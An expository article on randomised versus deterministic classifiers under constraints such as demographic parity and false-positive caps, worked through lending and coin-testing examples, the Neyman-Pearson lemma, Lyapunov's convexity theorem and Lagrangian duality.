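# Why classifiers trained under constraints may need to be randomised, and what a single fixed model loses

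## Classifiers, constraints and two ways to randomise

In machine learning, a classifier is a rule that takes data about a case and returns a label, such as "spam" or "not spam", or "accept" or "reject". Developers usually train a classifier to make as few errors as possible. Often they also impose a requirement on its behaviour, such as equal acceptance rates for men and women, or a limit on false alarms. The most accurate rule that meets such a requirement sometimes has to involve chance, so that two people with identical data can get different answers. This is called a randomised classifier, though much of the literature uses the word "stochastic". A deterministic classifier always gives the same input the same label.

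Take a lender that accepts or rejects applicants from two groups, $a$ and $b$. Each applicant has features $X$ (income, payment history, size of the loan), a group $A$, and a label $Y$, which is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, use much the same example, and point out that $X$ may include the group itself or something that correlates with it, such as a postcode. A deterministic classifier $h$ sends each $X$ to 1 (accept) or 0 (reject). Its error is the probability, over the whole population of applicants, that decision and label disagree:

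$$\mathrm{err}(h) = P[h(X) \neq Y].$$

Training picks $h$ from a model family, also called a hypothesis class: all linear rules, say, or all decision trees up to some size.

Many classifiers compute a score $s(X)$ and accept when it exceeds a threshold $t$. In credit scoring, the score rises with the predicted chance of repayment. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) uses American FICO credit scores as its case study. Lowering $t$ accepts more people who would repay and also more who would default.

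A rate is the share of a stated set of people who receive a given decision. For group $g$, the lender needs these:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{selection rate:}\quad & \mathrm{SR}_g(h) = P[h(X)=1 \mid A=g]\\
\text{true positive rate:}\quad & \mathrm{TPR}_g(h) = P[h(X)=1 \mid Y=1, A=g]\\
\text{false positive rate:}\quad & \mathrm{FPR}_g(h) = P[h(X)=1 \mid Y=0, A=g]
\end{aligned}$$

Dropping the condition on $A$ gives the rate across all applicants. A constraint is a required bound on a rate, on a difference between rates, or on an average loss. A classifier is feasible if it satisfies all its constraints. The group constraints below take the two-group form used in *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (Agarwal and Deshpande, 2022), except for equalised odds, which Hardt and colleagues introduced.

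| Constraint | Formula | What it asks of the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | $\mathrm{SR}_a = \mathrm{SR}_b$ | Lend to the same share of each group |
| Equal opportunity | $\mathrm{TPR}_a = \mathrm{TPR}_b$ | Give people who would repay the same chance in either group |
| Predictive equality | $\mathrm{FPR}_a = \mathrm{FPR}_b$ | Let through the same share of would-be defaulters in either group |
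| Equalised odds | $\mathrm{TPR}_a = \mathrm{TPR}_b$ and $\mathrm{FPR}_a = \mathrm{FPR}_b$ | Meet both of the preceding conditions |
| False positive cap | $\mathrm{FPR} \le \alpha$ | Let through at most a share $\alpha$ of all would-be defaulters |

Demographic parity has well-known defects. Hardt and colleagues, repeating an argument by Cynthia Dwork and others, point out that a lender can satisfy it by choosing good borrowers in one group and bad ones in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each group. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect predictor when the groups repay at different rates. Equalised odds always permits one, because a perfect predictor has a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 in both groups.

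In practice people usually allow some slack and require $\lvert \mathrm{SR}_a - \mathrm{SR}_b \rvert \le \varepsilon$ instead of exact equality. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, compare each group with the whole population instead of with the other group. With two groups this only rescales the slack, because a group's distance from the overall selection rate equals the gap between the groups times the other group's share of applicants. Some rules use ratios, such as the "four-fifths rule" in US employment guidelines, which asks that every group's selection rate be at least 80% of the highest group's. When group $a$ has the higher rate, this is still a linear inequality, $\mathrm{SR}_b \ge 0.8\,\mathrm{SR}_a$. Yang, Huang and Chang (2025), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, prove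 a general version for the common group constraints.

The false positive cap need not involve groups at all. Statisticians know the task of making as few false negatives as possible under such a cap as the Neyman-Pearson problem:

$$\min_h\; P[h(X)=0 \mid Y=1] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P[h(X)=1 \mid Y=0] \le \alpha.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, the lender approves at most 5% of would-be defaulters and, within that limit, rejects as few good borrowers as it can. Capping one error rate can make the other high. Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, ran a standard Neyman-Pearson method on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending among US defendants. They capped one error rate at 25%, and the other came out well above 25%.

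### Drawing a model or weighting a coin

A mixture is a list of models with a probability attached to each. The lender makes a fresh draw for each decision, choosing model $h$ with probability $Q(h)$ and using its prediction. The models with non-zero probability form the mixture's support. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) calls this a Gibbs classifier.

The alternative is to specify an acceptance probability $f(x)$, between 0 and 1, directly for each input $x$. The lender then flips a coin that lands on "accept" with that probability. Yang and colleagues define a randomised classifier this way. A deterministic classifier is the special case in which $f$ takes only the values 0 and 1, so the best randomised classifier is at least as good as the best deterministic one.

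Every mixture yields an acceptance probability: add up the weights of the models that accept $x$.

$$f_Q(x) = \sum_h Q(h)\,h(x)$$

*Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy* (Singh and Khim, 2021) gives an example of a classifier that randomly chooses between two thresholds on the probability of a positive label, using 0.2 with probability 0.3 and 0.4 with probability 0.7. If the lender used this classifier, an applicant with a 50% chance of repaying would clear both thresholds and always get the loan. An applicant with a 10% chance would clear neither and never get it. An applicant with a 30% chance would clear only the lower threshold, and so would get the loan with probability 0.3.

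The lender can also turn $f$ back into a mixture by drawing a number $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and accepting everyone whose $f(x)$ exceeds $u$. Each value of $u$ gives a deterministic rule, and the chance that $u$ falls below $f(x)$ is $f(x)$. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) therefore treats a published $f$ as equivalent to a published list of deterministic classifiers from which the decision-maker picks uniformly at random. However, the rules "accept if $f(x) > u$" may not belong to the lender's model family, so a mixture of linear rules, for example, cannot produce every $f$.

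### What mixing does to error and rates

Suppose the lender has trained two models. Model 1 accepts 60% of group $a$ and 40% of group $b$, with an error of 18%. Model 2 accepts 45% of group $a$ and 55% of group $b$, with an error of 24%. Neither satisfies demographic parity. Now let the lender use model 1 with probability 1/3 and model 2 with probability 2/3:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{SR}_a &= \tfrac13(60\%) + \tfrac23(45\%) = 50\%\\
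\mathrm{SR}_b &= \tfrac13(40\%) + \tfrac23(55\%) = 50\%\\
\mathrm{err} &= \tfrac13(18\%) + \tfrac23(24\%) = 22\%
\end{aligned}$$

The mixture is feasible although both of its members violate the constraint, and its error is lower than model 2's.

Plain averaging works here because the draw is independent of the applicant. Agarwal and colleagues give the general statement, which for the error and the false positive rate reads

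$$\mathrm{err}(Q) = \sum_h Q(h)\,\mathrm{err}(h), \qquad \mathrm{FPR}_g(Q) = \sum_h Q(h)\,\mathrm{FPR}_g(h).$$

Error and rates are thus linear in the mixing probabilities. For the rates, this also relies on the condition after the bar (being a would-be defaulter in group $g$) being independent of which model is drawn, so conditioning on it leaves the weights $Q(h)$ unchanged.

Some natural quantities fail this test, such as the share of borrowers who repay, $P[Y=1 \mid h(X)=1]$. Suppose one model accepts 10% of applicants, of whom 95% repay, and another accepts 90%, of whom 70% repay. Under an even mixture, 72.5% of borrowers repay, not the 82.5% you would get by averaging the two rates, because most loans come from the lenient model. Agarwal and colleagues exclude predictive parity, which equalises this share across groups, for this reason. A fixed floor on the share is easier to handle,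 because "at least 90% of borrowers repay" means $P[Y=1, h(X)=1] \ge 0.9\,P[h(X)=1]$, and both sides of that inequality are linear.

If we plot each model as a point, with its false positive rate on one axis and its true positive rate on the other, linearity means that the mixtures of two models fill the straight line between their points. Hardt and colleagues apply this to a lender who has only the yes-or-no output of an existing classifier. Within one group, that lender has four fixed policies: reject everyone, accept everyone, follow the classifier, or do the opposite. These policies are the corners of a quadrilateral, and the lender can reach the points inside it only by randomising among them.

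This also makes the search for a good mixture easier. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) looks for the most accurate probability distribution over thresholds under a fairness condition. The problem reduces to a linear programme, a type of optimisation that standard software solves reliably. Narasimhan, Ramaswamy and colleagues extend the idea to many labels in *Consistent Multiclass Algorithms for Complex Metrics and Constraints* (2022). They search over achievable confusion matrices, the tables that show how often items with each true label receive each predicted label.

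All of these quantities are averages over both the data and the classifier's random choices. Singh and Khim say that their expectation runs "over randomness both in the data and in the classifier", and Rava and Gang likewise average the error rates of a randomised rule over the randomness in its decisions. So the 50% acceptance rate in the example describes applicants and draws together, not either model alone. If the lender drew one model at random and kept it for a year, the two groups' acceptance rates that year would be either 60% and 40% or 45% and 55%. If it drew separately for each of 1,000 randomly arriving applicants from one group, that group's acceptance rate would typically be within a couple of percentage points of 50%. A deterministic rule with a 50% selection rate would show the same spread, since the applicants themselves vary. Each applicant still gets a yes or a no, and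 someone whom only model 1 would accept has a one-in-three chance of a yes.

### Why chance gains nothing without a constraint

Remove the constraint, and let the lender care only about error. Write $\eta(x) = P[Y=1 \mid X=x]$ for the probability that an applicant with features $x$ would repay. If the lender accepts such applicants with probability $f(x)$, it errs by accepting a defaulter or by rejecting a good borrower, with total probability

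$$f(x)\,(1-\eta(x)) + (1-f(x))\,\eta(x) = \eta(x) + f(x)\,(1 - 2\eta(x)).$$

This is a straight line in $f(x)$, so its lowest value lies at an end. When $\eta(x)$ is above 1/2, the line slopes down and the lender should always accept; when $\eta(x)$ is below 1/2, the lender should always reject. At exactly 1/2, every choice does equally well, including a coin flip. Choosing this way for each $x$ separately minimises the total error and gives a deterministic rule, the Bayes optimal classifier. Agarwal and Deshpande describe this rule as optimal among all deterministic and randomised classifiers.

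Unequal costs only move the threshold. If a default costs the lender four times as much as turning away a good borrower, the best rule accepts when $\eta(x)$ exceeds 0.8.

A lender confined to a limited model family also doesn't need to randomise, for a simpler reason. The error of a mixture is a weighted average of its members' errors, so it cannot be lower than the error of the most accurate member. The lender can use that member alone without losing accuracy.

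Both arguments assume that the objective is an average over people. Singh and Khim show how randomising can help when it is not. Suppose every case has the same input, some labels are positive and some negative, and performance is measured by multiplying the probability of a true positive by that of a true negative. A deterministic rule treats every case alike, so one of these probabilities is zero, whereas a fair coin maximises the product. Both arguments also assume that applicants can't change their features in response to the rule. For cases where they can, *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* has examples in which a randomised classifier is more accurate than any deterministic one.

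With an average loss and fixed features, randomising can help only if there is a constraint. Under a constraint, the lender can no longer decide each $x$ separately, because accepting more people in one part of the population changes what it may do elsewhere. It also cannot simply keep the most accurate model in a mixture, because that model may violate the constraint, as model 1 does in the example.

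Whether the lender then needs to randomise depends on the data and the available models. The data may contain atoms, which are single input values with positive probability, and a deterministic rule must either accept everyone who shares such a value or reject them all. Theorists often rule out atoms by assuming continuous distributions, but Zhang and colleagues note that this assumption may fail for discrete data. The lender may also need to randomise if the model family is limited, because it may contain no single model with the required rates even when no two applicants have the same input values.

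## When many people share the same data

Suppose 20% of the applicants in a group have identical data. A deterministic rule must treat them all the same way, so changing its decision on them moves the group's selection rate by 20 percentage points. If a constraint requires a rate in between, the lender may need to randomise some decisions to reach it. Statisticians met the same difficulty in the 1930s when they worked out how best to test a hypothesis.

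### The Neyman-Pearson lemma

Toss a coin ten times to find out whether it favours heads. A test at the 5% level may call a fair coin biased at most 5% of the time, which is a false positive cap with $\alpha = 0.05$. These are the chances of the most extreme results, for a fair coin and for one that lands heads 80% of the time:

| Heads | Fair coin | 80% coin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/1024 (0.1%) | 10.7% |
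| 9 | 10/1024 (1.0%) | 26.8% |
| 8 | 45/1024 (4.4%) | 30.2% |

If the test calls the coin biased at nine or more heads, its false positive rate is 11/1024, or about 1.1%. Adding eight heads brings the rate to 56/1024, about 5.5%, which breaks the cap. No threshold on the number of heads gives 5%. A randomised test can get there by always calling the coin biased at nine or ten heads, and doing so at eight heads with probability

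$$\gamma = \frac{0.05 - 11/1024}{45/1024} \approx 0.89.$$

The randomised test catches the 80% coin about 65% of the time, against 38% for the threshold at nine.

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that tests of this form are the best possible. Let $p_1(x)$ be the probability of seeing $x$ when the label is 1 (the coin is biased) and $p_0(x)$ the probability when the label is 0 (the coin is fair). The lemma says that, among all rules with a false positive rate of at most $\alpha$, the following one has the highest true positive rate:

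$$f^*(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p_1(x) > k\,p_0(x)\\ \gamma & \text{if } p_1(x) = k\,p_0(x)\\ 0 & \text{if } p_1(x) < k\,p_0(x) \end{cases}$$

Here $k \ge 0$ and $\gamma$ are set so that the false positive rate is exactly $\alpha$. The proof is short. Take any other rule $f$ that respects the cap. Where $p_1 - k p_0$ is positive, $f^*$ is 1 and so at least as large as $f$; where it is negative, $f^*$ is 0 and so at most as large. Hence every term of $\sum_x (f^*(x) - f(x))(p_1(x) - k\,p_0(x))$ is zero or positive, and rearranging the sum gives

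$$\mathrm{TPR}(f^*) - \mathrm{TPR}(f) \;\ge\; k\,\bigl(\alpha - \mathrm{FPR}(f)\bigr) \;\ge\; 0.$$

For the lender, the ratio $p_1(x)/p_0(x)$ rises with the repayment probability $\eta(x)$. Under the lemma, the lender therefore sets a threshold on $\eta$ and flips a weighted coin to decide on applicants exactly at the threshold.

Randomising helps in the coin test because the tester looks only at the number of heads. There are 1,024 possible sequences of tosses, each with probability 1/1024 under a fair coin. A deterministic test could call the coin biased on the 11 sequences with nine or more heads and on 40 of the 45 sequences with eight, chosen in advance. Its false positive rate is 51/1024, or 4.98%, and it detects the 80% coin 64.4% of the time, nearly as often as the randomised test. The order of the tosses gives no information about the bias and is used only to break the tie between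 sequences with eight heads.

Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan (2025), in *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints*, extend the lemma to several constraints and more than two possible decisions. They assume that some randomised classifier satisfies every constraint with some slack. Each constraint then has a multiplier, and for each input an optimal classifier picks a decision that minimises the loss plus the constraint terms, weighted by their multipliers. It needs to randomise only where two or more decisions tie for the minimum. If such ties have probability zero, the optimal classifier is deterministic.

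### A lending example with three kinds of applicant

Agarwal and Deshpande give a small example in which the need for chance comes from a fairness constraint. Scaled up to 800 applicants in two equal groups, with two possible inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, it looks like this:

| Group | Input | Applicants | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | $x_1$ | 400 | 300 | 100 |
| $b$ | $x_1$ | 200 | 100 | 100 |
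| $b$ | $x_2$ | 200 | 0 | 200 |

The lender may treat the groups differently, so each row is a separate cell, and a deterministic rule either accepts or rejects everyone in a cell. Everyone in group $a$ shares one cell, so that group's selection rate is 0 or 1. Group $b$ can have a rate of 0, 1/2 or 1. Demographic parity requires the two rates to be equal, so the lender must accept everyone or reject everyone. Accepting everyone includes 400 defaulters, and rejecting everyone excludes 400 good borrowers. The error is 1/2 either way.

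Now suppose the lender accepts each member of group $a$ with probability 1/2 and, in group $b$, accepts everyone with $x_1$ and rejects everyone with $x_2$. Both groups have a selection rate of 1/2. In group $a$, the lender accepts 50 defaulters and rejects 150 good borrowers on average. In group $b$, it accepts 100 defaulters with $x_1$ and makes no errors on applicants with $x_2$. The expected total is 300 errors among 800 applicants, or 3/8.

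One might expect the difference to fade once the lender allows some slack, but in this example it grows at first. Let the selection rates differ by up to $e$. The best randomised rule keeps group $b$ at 1/2 and raises group $a$ to $1/2 + e$. Group $a$ is half the population and three quarters of its members would repay, so each extra unit of selection rate lowers the error by 1/4. For $e$ between 0 and 1/2, the lowest randomised error is

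$$\frac{3}{8} - \frac{e}{4}.$$

The deterministic lender can't use the slack gradually. Until $e$ reaches 1/2, only the constant rules are feasible.

| Permitted gap $e$ | Best randomised error | Best deterministic error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 35% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 31.25% | 50% |
| 0.49 | 25.25% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 25% |

At $e = 1/2$ the lender can accept all of group $a$ and half of group $b$, which is also the most accurate rule without any constraint. When $e$ is just below $1/2$, requiring a deterministic rule lowers accuracy by almost 25 percentage points.

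A tiny change in the population can have the same effect. Suppose each group has 200 applicants with $x_1$, who all repay, and 200 with $x_2$, who all default. Accepting exactly those with $x_1$ gives parity and no errors. Now suppose one defaulter in group $b$ instead has input $x_1$ and repays, so that group $b$ has 201 good borrowers and 199 defaulters. Under exact parity, a deterministic lender can again use only the constant rules, and its lowest error rate rises from zero to 399/800. A randomised rule can accept each of the 201 good borrowers in group $b$ with probability 200/201 and make one error on average.

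*Optimal Fair Learning Robust to Adversarial Distribution Shift* (Agarwal, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) proves a general result of this kind for demographic parity, equal opportunity and predictive equality. When the distribution changes slightly, the accuracy of the best randomised fair classifier changes at most in proportion, a guarantee that the best deterministic fair classifier lacks.

### Thresholding by probability mass

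The randomised rule in the lending example is an instance of Agarwal and Deshpande's "mass-threshold" classifier. This classifier scores each cell by the share of its members who would repay, ranks the cells within each group from highest score to lowest, and accepts the top fraction $r$ of each group. If the cut falls inside a cell, the lender draws lots within that cell, so at most one cell in each group needs a lottery.

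They prove that for some value of $r$ this is the most accurate classifier with exact demographic parity. The theorem covers both randomised and deterministic rules and holds whatever the shape of the distribution, provided the lender knows the distribution and is allowed to use group membership.

For a fixed $r$, the mass-threshold classifier selects at rate $r$ in both groups by construction, so it satisfies parity. Any other rule with the same rate must accept some people from a lower-scoring cell while rejecting some from a higher-scoring cell in the same group, unless the two rules differ only within tied scores. Moving a probability mass $m$ of acceptances from the cell with score $s$ to the one with score $s' > s$ keeps the selection rate the same and reduces the error by $2m(s' - s)$. Repeating such swaps leads to the mass-threshold classifier.

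It remains to choose $r$. Raising it slightly accepts more people from the current cell in each group, and the error changes at the rate

$$P(A=a)\,(1 - 2s_a) + P(A=b)\,(1 - 2s_b),$$

where $s_a$ and $s_b$ are the scores of those cells. The scores can only fall as $r$ rises, so this slope can only increase. The error is therefore a convex function of $r$, made of straight pieces that meet where a cell ends in one group or the other. In the lending example the slope is $-1/4$ up to $r = 1/2$ and $+1/4$ afterwards, and the error runs from 1/2 down to 3/8 and back up to 1/2.

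A function made of straight pieces has a minimum at one of the joints, so the lender can find the best $r$ by trying only the values at which some cell ends. At such a value, at least one group needs no randomisation. With two groups, that leaves at most one cell to randomise. If that cell combines several inputs with equal scores, the lender can make a fixed decision for all but one of them. This fits the 2025 paper's finding that the best randomised fair classifier randomises on at most one data point.

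The 2025 paper describes such a classifier as "nearly-deterministic". It gives a fixed decision on nearly all inputs, but many people may share an input on which it randomises. In the lending example, everyone in group $a$, which is half of all applicants, shares the one randomised input and so faces a coin flip.

For predictive equality, Agarwal and Deshpande choose a separate accepted fraction for each group so that the false positive rates are equal. The argument about straight pieces still applies, and the proof for equal opportunity is analogous. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) allows slack in the constraint. Its main analysis assumes that repayment probabilities within each group have a density, so the probability that a person falls exactly on the decision boundary is zero. An appendix proves that an optimal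 rule exists even without that assumption, but the lender may have to randomise for people on the boundary.

### Measures other than accuracy

Singh and Khim prove a similar theorem for performance measures that are not averages over people. They consider any measure that depends only on the confusion matrix and never gets worse when a classifier corrects a mistake. They show that for every randomised classifier, some rule of the following form does at least as well: accept when $\eta(x) > t$, reject when $\eta(x) < t$, and accept with probability $p$ when $\eta(x) = t$.

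They call the pair $(t, p)$ a stochastic threshold. It relies on chance much less than the earlier mixture of thresholds at 0.2 and 0.4, because a stochastic threshold at 0.3, for example, randomises only for people at exactly 0.3. Unlike most earlier theorems of this type, Singh and Khim's does not assume that $\eta(X)$ has a continuous distribution.

A numerical example in the paper needs one correction. The input $x$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and $\eta(x)$ is 0 in the first third of the range, 1/2 in the middle third and 1 in the last. Performance is again the probability of a true positive times that of a true negative. The best stochastic threshold accepts half of the middle third at random and scores $(5/12)^2 = 25/144$, about 0.174. The paper says that deterministic classifiers reach at most 1/6, about 0.167, but this limit applies to classifiers that use a fixed threshold on $\eta$,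 which must accept or reject the middle third as a block. The rule "accept if $x \ge 1/2$" is also deterministic, and it scores 25/144 because it accepts exactly half of the middle third. It can do this because the distribution of $\eta(x)$ has an atom at 1/2 but the distribution of $x$ has no atoms, so a rule that uses $x$ directly can split the middle third.

Singh and Khim also tested for a benefit on real data, a public set of 284,807 card transactions of which 492 were fraudulent. They removed some of the legitimate transactions and scored each transaction by the share of frauds among its $k$ nearest neighbours. The 29 features are continuous, but with $k = 4$ the score can take only five values, so its distribution has large atoms. Over 100 random splits, stochastic thresholds generally beat deterministic ones by a small margin for values of $k$ from 2 to 128.

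It is hard to credit that margin to the theorem. The experiment measured performance by the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged transactions that are fraudulent with the share of frauds that the classifier flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\mathrm{TP}}{2\,\mathrm{TP} + \mathrm{FP} + \mathrm{FN}}.$$

Here TP, FP and FN are the probabilities of a true positive, a false positive and a false negative. As $p$ goes from 0 to 1 at a given $t$, the top and bottom of this fraction both change linearly. Such a ratio never rises and then falls, so one of the two deterministic choices, $p = 0$ or $p = 1$, does at least as well as anything in between. The margin more likely comes from how the experiment tuned its thresholds on limited data. The result is weak evidence that atoms substantially reduce performance in practice.

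### When a deterministic rule can match any randomised one

The order of the coin tosses and the rule $x \ge 1/2$ both replace chance with a detail of the data. *Relations Among Certain Ranges of Vector Measures* (Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz, 1951) gives a condition under which this is always possible. In its setting, a statistician sees an observation from one of finitely many distributions, without knowing which, and chooses among finitely many actions. If none of the distributions has an atom, then for every randomised rule there is a deterministic rule with exactly the same expected loss under each distribution.

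In the lender's case, suppose the distribution of features is atomless among good borrowers and among defaulters in each of groups $a$ and $b$. Then for any randomised classifier, some deterministic one has the same true and false positive rates in both groups. Those four rates, together with the make-up of the population, determine the overall error and all the rates in the group constraints described earlier. The lender therefore loses no accuracy by using a deterministic classifier, as long as any deterministic rule is allowed.

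The result rests on a theorem that Aleksei Lyapunov published in 1940. Given $n$ atomless distributions $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_n$, each set $S$ of inputs corresponds to a point in $n$-dimensional space whose coordinates are its probabilities, $(\mu_1(S), \dots, \mu_n(S))$. Lyapunov proved that these points form a convex set, meaning one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The empty set gives the point $(0, \dots, 0)$ and the set of all inputs gives $(1, \dots, 1)$, so by convexity $(0.3, \dots, 0.3)$ is also one of these points. This means that a single set of inputs contains exactly 30% of every distribution.

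That lets the lender replace a coin. If a randomised rule accepts everyone with probability 0.3, the lender can accept the people in that set instead. For a rule whose acceptance probability varies between applicants, Dvoretzky and colleagues first show that some rule with finitely many acceptance probabilities has the same rates. With four distributions and a yes-or-no decision, 32 values are enough. They then divide the inputs into regions on which the probability is constant and apply Lyapunov's theorem to each region. They also show that the new rule never has to take an action to which the original rule gave zero probability, so applicants whom the randomised rule was certain to accept or reject still get the same decision.

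With atoms, the points that deterministic rules can reach may have gaps between them. In the lending example, deterministic rules can reach only six isolated pairs of selection rates, while randomised rules can reach every pair in the square around them.

The theorem guarantees that a matching rule exists but doesn't specify it, and the rule can be odd. Suppose a feature $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 among defaulters, while among good borrowers higher values are more common, with density $2x$. A lender who accepts each applicant with probability 0.3 has true and false positive rates of 30%. The deterministic rule "accept if $x$ is between 0.35 and 0.65" has the same rates, because $0.65 - 0.35 = 0.3$ and $0.65^2 - 0.35^2 = 0.3$. But it rejects everyone above 0.65, the people most likely to repay. With more distributions to match, the accepted set may split into many pieces.

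The matching rule may also lie outside the lender's model family. In this example it is not a threshold on $x$, so a lender who uses only thresholds can't adopt it. This restriction matters much less for sufficiently flexible models, and proofs that such models don't need mixtures use the same convexity.

The restriction to finitely many actions is unnecessary. Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2005), in *On Dvoretzky–Wald–Wolfowitz theorem on nonrandomized statistical decisions*, extend the theorem to very general sets of decisions and loss functions, so it also covers a lender who chooses an interest rate from a continuous range.

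### How heavy atoms are in practice

A lender can estimate from its own data how much an atom might matter. The best randomised rule under exact demographic parity needs to randomise at only one input. If the lender rounds the acceptance probability at that input to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, the probability changes by at most 1/2. The group's selection rate therefore changes by at most half the atom's share of the group, and the error changes by at most half its share of all applicants. If the permitted gap between the groups is larger than half the atom's share of the group, the resulting deterministic rule is feasible and nearly as accurate. A heavy atom also limits how closely any deterministic classifier can approximate a given randomised one. Singh and Khim relate their result to a lower bound of this kind by Andrew Cotter and colleagues.

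How many people share the same data depends mostly on how finely the data describe them. Suppose a lender records income in four bands, loan size in three, and payment history as good or bad. That makes 24 possible inputs, and the average one holds about 4% of a group. Replacing a random decision at one input with a fixed one would typically shift the group's selection rate by no more than two percentage points, though the shift could be larger for a combination that many more people share. If the lender also records exact income and the age of each account, few applicants will have identical data and the problem mostly disappears.

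Detailed data can still contain atoms, which are inputs shared by many people. First-time borrowers may all have the same blank credit history, and software often fills missing entries with a single default value. Atoms tend to matter more for small groups, because their effect depends on the share of the group they cover. If 1% of all applicants have the same input, and they all belong to a group that makes up 5% of applicants, that input covers 20% of the group.

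Ties in a score are more common than ties in the data. A decision tree with eight final branches gives at most eight different scores, however many features it uses, and rounding scores can also create ties. The lender can break these ties without randomising by looking at the underlying features, provided they differ between the tied applicants and the lender is allowed to use them.

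## When the available models are limited

A lender may need to randomise even if no two applicants have the same data, because it can only choose from certain models. Suppose a regulator has approved two scorecards and the lender must use one of them for each decision. Both take income to the penny, so the data contain no atoms. The gap in this table is the selection rate of group $a$ minus that of group $b$:

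| Model | Error | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | +0.05 |
| B | 0.20 | −0.05 |

If the gap must be at most 0, model B is the only single model that is feasible, and its error is 0.20. A mixture that uses model A with probability $q$ has a gap of $0.1q - 0.05$ and an error of $0.2 - 0.1q$. The constraint allows $q$ up to 1/2, where the error is 0.15. If the gap must equal 0, neither model is feasible alone, and the even mixture is the only option.

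As in the lending example with atoms, loosening the constraint slightly helps only a lender who randomises. For a permitted gap $e$ between 0 and 0.05, the best mixture has an error of $0.15 - e$. The best single model has an error of 0.20 until $e$ reaches 0.05, when model A becomes feasible and the error falls to 0.10.

A lender free to use any rule would not need the lottery. By the theorem of Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz, some fixed rule has the same rates as the even mixture, but it is not one of the two approved scorecards.

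### What mixtures can reach

We can plot each model as a point, with its gap on the horizontal axis and its error on the vertical axis. The mixtures of A and B fill the straight line between their points, as in the earlier plot of false and true positive rates. With more models, the mixtures fill the convex hull, which is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the points. A lender who uses one model can reach only the points themselves.

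For any limit on the gap, the best mixture lies on the lower edge of this hull. How much the lender gains by mixing depends on how far the best feasible model lies above that edge. If the lender also had a model C with a gap of 0 and an error of 0.18, C would be feasible and better than B, but the even mixture of A and B would still have an error 0.03 lower. If C's error were 0.12 instead, C would lie below the line from A to B, and the lender could use it alone.

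### Putting a price on the constraint

Developers often handle a constraint by charging for violations. With the limit on the gap at 0, the Lagrangian is

$$L(h,\lambda) = \mathrm{err}(h) + \lambda\,\mathrm{gap}(h),$$

where the multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ is the price of one unit of gap. The hope is that at the right price, the model with the lowest total will also be the best feasible model. In the example, it isn't:

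| Price $\lambda$ | Total for A | Total for B | Lower total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.175 | A |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | tie |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | B |

The two models have equal Lagrangians when $0.10 + 0.05\lambda = 0.20 - 0.05\lambda$, which gives $\lambda = 1$. Minimising the Lagrangian selects A, which violates the constraint, when $\lambda < 1$ and B, which overcorrects, when $\lambda > 1$, so no value of $\lambda$ leads to a gap of exactly 0.

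The lowest total at any price is also a lower bound on the error of every feasible model. If $h$ is feasible, its gap is zero or negative, so the term $\lambda\,\mathrm{gap}(h)$ cannot raise the total, and

$$\mathrm{err}(h) \;\ge\; L(h,\lambda) \;\ge\; \min_{h'} L(h',\lambda).$$

The best such bound is the highest value of the minimum, which is 0.15 at $\lambda = 1$. The best feasible model has an error of 0.20. The difference, 0.05, is the duality gap.

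Allowing mixtures of models closes the gap between the bound and the lowest achievable error. A mixture's total is a weighted average of its members' totals, so mixing does not change the minimum, and the bound stays at 0.15. The even mixture satisfies the constraints and has an error of exactly 0.15.

Adding model C (error 0.18) to the list shrinks the duality gap for single models to 0.03, but minimising the Lagrangian still never selects C. C's total is 0.18 for every value of the multiplier, and either A or B always has a total of 0.15 or less. A developer who trains with many different multipliers and keeps the model with the lowest total each time would therefore miss the best feasible single model.

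### A game with no stable pair of choices

*Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan, 2018) describes the Lagrangian as a game. One player picks the model to make $L$ small, and the other picks the Lagrange multiplier to make it large. A pair of choices is stable, or a pure Nash equilibrium, if neither player could do better by changing only their own choice.

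Let the penalty weight range from 0 to 3. Against model A, the penalty player does best at 3, because the gap is positive. At 3, the model player prefers B, which has the lower total (0.05, compared with 0.25 for A). Against B, the penalty player does best at 0, because the gap is negative. At 0, the model player switches back to A. The choices cycle, so no pair of model and penalty weight is stable.

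Setting a low maximum for the Lagrange multiplier would stop the cycle at a model that violates the constraint. With a maximum of 0.5, for example, model A and a multiplier of 0.5 form a stable pair.

The problem can also arise when models vary continuously. Cotter and colleagues give an example with two parameters that range over a rectangle. The loss is dome-shaped, and three linear constraints leave a triangle of feasible settings inside the rectangle. Adding the linear constraints, each multiplied by a penalty weight, keeps the loss dome-shaped, so its lowest point is always at a corner of the rectangle. All four corners are infeasible, so whichever one the model player picks, the player setting the penalty weights can gain by raising the weight on a constraint that the corner violates.

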